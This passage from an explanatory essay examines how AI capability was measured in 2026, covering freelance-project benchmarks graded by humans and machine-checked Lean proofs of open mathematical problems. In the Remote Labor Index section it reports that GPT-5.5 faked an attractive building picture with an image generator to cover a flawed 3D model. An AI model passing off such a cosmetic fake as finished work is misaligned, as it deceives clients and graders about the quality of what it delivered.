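where Y is the output of the stage, X is the supply of code and H is human effort. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate of how easily one input can replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low). If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to the cube root of 2, or 1.26, because the human term stays the same. Doubling both inputs would double output.

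The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025, although the increase varied a lot between stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any store, and a growing share did not attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to discover them.

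This study was not randomised, and developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy period. The researchers reduced this risk by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The study also mostly covers public projects, so it could miss large gains in software that companies build for their own use. It shows why a gain at one stage of work is a poor estimate of the gain in finished products, but it can't be used to judge how good the models are, because a much better coder would face the same bottlenecks.

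### Paid projects and a fixed standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects without human help, which makes the results easier to attribute to the AI. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers who had done them for pay, and include product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's original instructions and files and must deliver finished work. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that they do not end up in training data.

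Three human graders independently compare the agent's work on each project with what the professional delivered. They judge whether the agent's work meets the instructions at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

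The two approaches gave different results when Epoch AI tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models earned an average of 65% on the scoring guides for tasks such as graphic design and research planning. Yet none of the six models in Epoch's later tests met its standard for employees. A design that gets two thirds of the details right may still be of no use to a client.

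The Remote Labor Index's graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence that their grading was reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, since both would reject nearly every project. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

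Language models scored the work too generously to replace the human graders. The Decoder reports that an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, although it ranked the models in the right order. A fair grader has to open the files in professional software and inspect them. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed.

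The share of projects that met the human graders' standard rose quickly.

| System | Results published | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score rose from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 (41.3%) in 13 months. Chance could easily move a score of 41.3% by six percentage points, but it cannot explain a rise of nearly 39. A looser standard can't easily explain it either, because the researchers set the standard when almost every attempt was failing, and graders compare each attempt with the same professional work. Graders' tastes could still drift, and having them regrade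 some of the 2025 work would show whether this had happened.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the July models had better supporting software than the earlier ones. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article about the July results, this included a second agent that played a demanding client, checked the files and sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. Part of the rise between October and July may therefore have come from the software and the larger budget. The whole system can do more, but not all of that gain should count as improvement in the underlying model.

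A score of 41.3% is not the share of remote work that AI can do, because the index leaves out jobs that require talking with a client or working in a team, and it counts a small project as much as a large one. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total price. Cheaper projects were not necessarily quicker to do, and 新智元 reports that on this index, unlike on coding tasks, the time a project takes a person is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI.

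## Machine-checked proofs of open problems

People judge whether an agent's work on the Remote Labor Index is good enough, but a program can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, using the same rules whoever wrote the proof. In 2026, AI models produced proofs that passed such checks for problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### How a program checks a proof

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof that David Hilbert introduced about a century ago. A proof of a statement is a list of statements that ends with it. Each statement in the list must be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier ones of the form "A" and "if A, then B".

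Suppose a list contains "6 is even" and "if 6 is even, then 6 × 6 is even". The next line can then be "6 × 6 is even". A program can confirm this by matching symbols, without using the meaning of "even". ELIZA also matched symbols without understanding them, but its rules only produced plausible replies, whereas rules of logic never lead from true statements to a false one.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a very short example:

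`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

In Lean, 1 + 1 = 2 can be proved with `rfl`, which means that both sides come to the same value. Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects proofs, works out both sides and finds that they match. It would reject the same proof of 1 + 1 = 3, however well someone argued for it.

Authors can still leave gaps, for example by writing `sorry` in place of a missing step or by adding an axiom that assumes what they want to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore covers whether the whole project compiles, whether that includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

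In November 2026, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran checks of this kind on Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Two kernels that other programmers had written independently also accepted the whole proof. This is a useful control because a kernel can have bugs, and separately written kernels are unlikely to share the same one. Lean had a bug that affected the reliability of its verdicts, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

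### Why an open problem is a strong test

If nobody has proved a theorem, its proof can't be in a model's training data. The questioner can't give the proof away by accident either, which is what Pfungst tested for with the horse Clever Hans. A model may have learned the relevant techniques from earlier papers, but so have the mathematicians who failed to solve the problem.

A request to prove a conjecture can still suggest that experts expect it to be true, but this is a small hint compared with a proof. Some results of 2026 also went against what experts had conjectured. Aaronson (2026) describes how an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for faster ways to solve two standard problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Conjectures roughly fifty years old held that no such improvement was possible,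 so the model was not just confirming what its questioners believed.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it takes a different ability from finding a proof. A famous problem is much less likely to have a forgotten solution, because specialists would probably know about it.

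Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, already had a proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked version, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. This shows that Claude can carry out a very large amount of exact reasoning, but not that it could have found the proof's main ideas.

### What VP ≠ VNP means

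On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both calculations combine every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, whose determinant is 0 and permanent is 450.

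A table with 3 rows has six such products, but one with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The determinant has shortcuts that take only a polynomial number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of rows. Nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent.

VP is, roughly, the class of calculations that need only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP also includes sums of exponentially many such calculations. The permanent is among the hardest calculations in VNP, so if it were in VP, everything else in VNP would be too. VP ≠ VNP therefore means that computing the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

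Anthropic's model proved that the number of steps is at least

$$2^{c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant c. To see why this is more than any polynomial, we can write $n^k$ as $2^{k\log_2 n}$. The exponent in the new bound is larger as soon as $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$ exceeds k/c, which eventually happens however large k is. It may take a very long time. If c were 1, the bound would overtake $n^{10}$ only for tables with more than 10³⁰¹ rows. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker. Both are still far below the roughly $2^n$ steps that the best known method needs.

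*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with 440,000 lines of Lean. The two proofs give different bounds, which suggests that neither is just a copy of the other.

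### How Aaronson and Fortnow judged the result

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the Lean files certify the proofs to a considerably higher standard than journals normally demand. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the VP ≠ VNP result the most important of the year in his field "for now", which he thought revealed a lot about 2026. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought it went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to New Scientist comments relayed by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

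Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow took the result as strong evidence about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Ordinary computers can work on the individual bits of a number as well as add and multiply, and Fortnow explained that the new proofs give no technique for handling this extra power. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ rose only from 95% to 96%.

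They disagree more about what AI will do next. Aaronson said he had no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come in a week or a year. Fortnow's advice in December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), was "don't hold your breath". His specific reason is the missing technique, but one of his broader reasons has since weakened. In June, on Computational Complexity (2026), he saw a "huge chasm" between the Erdős problems that AI was solving and the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that include P versus NP, but five months later AI proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

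### Why the number of problems tried matters

A famous proof shows that a model can solve one very hard problem, but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives some idea of the success rate, with 722 manuscripts containing full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Aaronson, OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and each solved problem took about three hours of computing on average. The model was OpenAI's latest internal one, not a special system of thousands of agents, so the results are fairly direct evidence of what a single model can do.

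The model therefore made progress on about 9.3% of the problems, and fully solved somewhat fewer. Someone who saw only the 372 successes could not tell whether it usually succeeds or usually fails. Aaronson's post first gave the number of problems tried as 8,000, which implied a success rate of about 5% from the same manuscripts. In June, Fortnow had written that there were hundreds of failures for every AI proof. His figure was an impression, and the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty, but success on nearly one open problem in ten is a much higher rate.

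The number of problems tried also affects how much we should trust a manuscript that no program has checked. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes convincing but false proofs for 5% of the other 3,600. Of the resulting 580 manuscripts, 180 (31%) would be wrong. A proof checker would reject those 180 and accept the other 400 however many attempts had failed, because a proof is valid if every step is correct, even if the model found it by luck. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, testing many versions of a model and publishing the best one inflates the score.

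In the real release, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it doesn't check whether this is the statement people care about. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it even though it is the wrong theorem.

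For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the mismatch is larger and easier to spot because the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, settles a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper. Counting every paper with Lean code would therefore overstate the number of machine-checked solutions.

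A similar problem arose in late October, when both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one, but some of them were other instances of the models that had written the proof, so they may repeat the writer's mistakes.

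The best protection is to specify the statement separately from the proof. Lean's manual describes a tool called Comparator, which confirms that a submitted proof establishes exactly the trusted statement it is given. For the Riemann hypothesis, the trusted statement came from Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that human experts check carefully. Some statements are much harder to check. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones. It treats the existence of a proof as the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

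### How to divide the credit

A proof checker doesn't record who had the ideas. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

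*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another algorithms paper from the same month, acknowledges only that OpenAI's models "assisted with the development of some proofs" and with the writing. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had supplied the proof and Claude wrote it out in Lean. Of the three projects, only the spanning-tree paper credits a model with the main ideas.

These accounts are self-reports, and people can badly misjudge what AI contributed to their own work, as the developers in METR's trial did. A company's account can also leave people out. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that the October papers name only "OpenAI" as author, although the company had hired mathematicians who worked on them anonymously. Publishing the prompts and transcripts would help others check such accounts, as would giving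 the same model only the problem and seeing whether it finds the main idea again.

### How new the ideas are

Checking a proof doesn't show whether it is original either. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs end with diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but the models combined it with much less familiar steps. They also didn't use the algebraic geometry that a long-running research programme had developed for this problem, so they were not simply completing the plan human experts had laid out.

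OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain a more unusual idea. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. After a first look at the proof, she told Aaronson, her husband, that it used a "completely new bizarre code", a code being a way of representing information. After studying the proof with colleagues for weeks, she still described the code as the innovation. Her opinion is also an attribution, but she knows the earlier attempts and had time to look for precedents.

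### Success without a checker

The same manuscript also shows how well the model explains a proof, which Lean can't check. Moshkovitz found the manuscript so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and she thought many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow replies to such complaints that early versions of human proofs are often messy too. The comparison is fair, but a model that can settle a famous conjecture and not explain how is clearly better at the proving part of a mathematician's job than at the explaining part. METR found a similar weakness on tasks that require judgment.

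Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes how a mathematician uses the public models day to day. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find mistakes, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter, for the good reason that their errors are not independent. He also says the models need considerable supervision, though this may be less true of models released since he wrote in early October.

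### Whether solving is understanding

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, among the strongest critics of the October release, argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read, criticise and generalise it until it becomes part of how they think. They distinguish mechanical "solving" from this human "understanding", and warn that hundreds of unreadable proofs will use up the limited attention the process depends on. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, makes a related point by quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston, who thought mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Friedman believes results verified by Lean, but calls this belief an appeal to authority, because he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof.

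These are good reasons to care whether people understand a proof, but like Hofstadter's complaint about Deep Blue, they concern what people learn rather than what the model can do. Also, if understanding is defined as a human process, no model can qualify, whatever it proves.

Other mathematicians care less about who or what makes the discovery. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), thinks the goal should be to expand public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. Aaronson expected sceptics to dismiss the solved problems as "glorified contest puzzles", which would be a clear example of the AI effect. Whole research communities had spent years on many of these problems, so their importance was well established before a model solved them.

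Whether a model understands mathematics depends on which ability we mean. A model that proves an open conjecture easily meets Weizenbaum's standard of drawing valid conclusions, but people often expect more, such as intuition. Fortnow remembers checking every step of a difficult proof as a student in 1985, but he "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. A model that finds a proof may also be unable to give the intuition. This can be tested by asking it to explain the main idea, adapt that idea to a related problem or predict where that idea would fail. Moshkovitz did something similar when she asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the Unique Games proof achieves, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper.

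The proofs are weaker evidence that models can tell which questions are worth asking, because people had already posed the famous problems. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics rather than ask, as spectators, what will happen to it. Lean can't be used to judge whether a question is interesting. Mathematicians could compare questions from people and models without knowing which came from whom, though their verdicts would again depend partly on taste.
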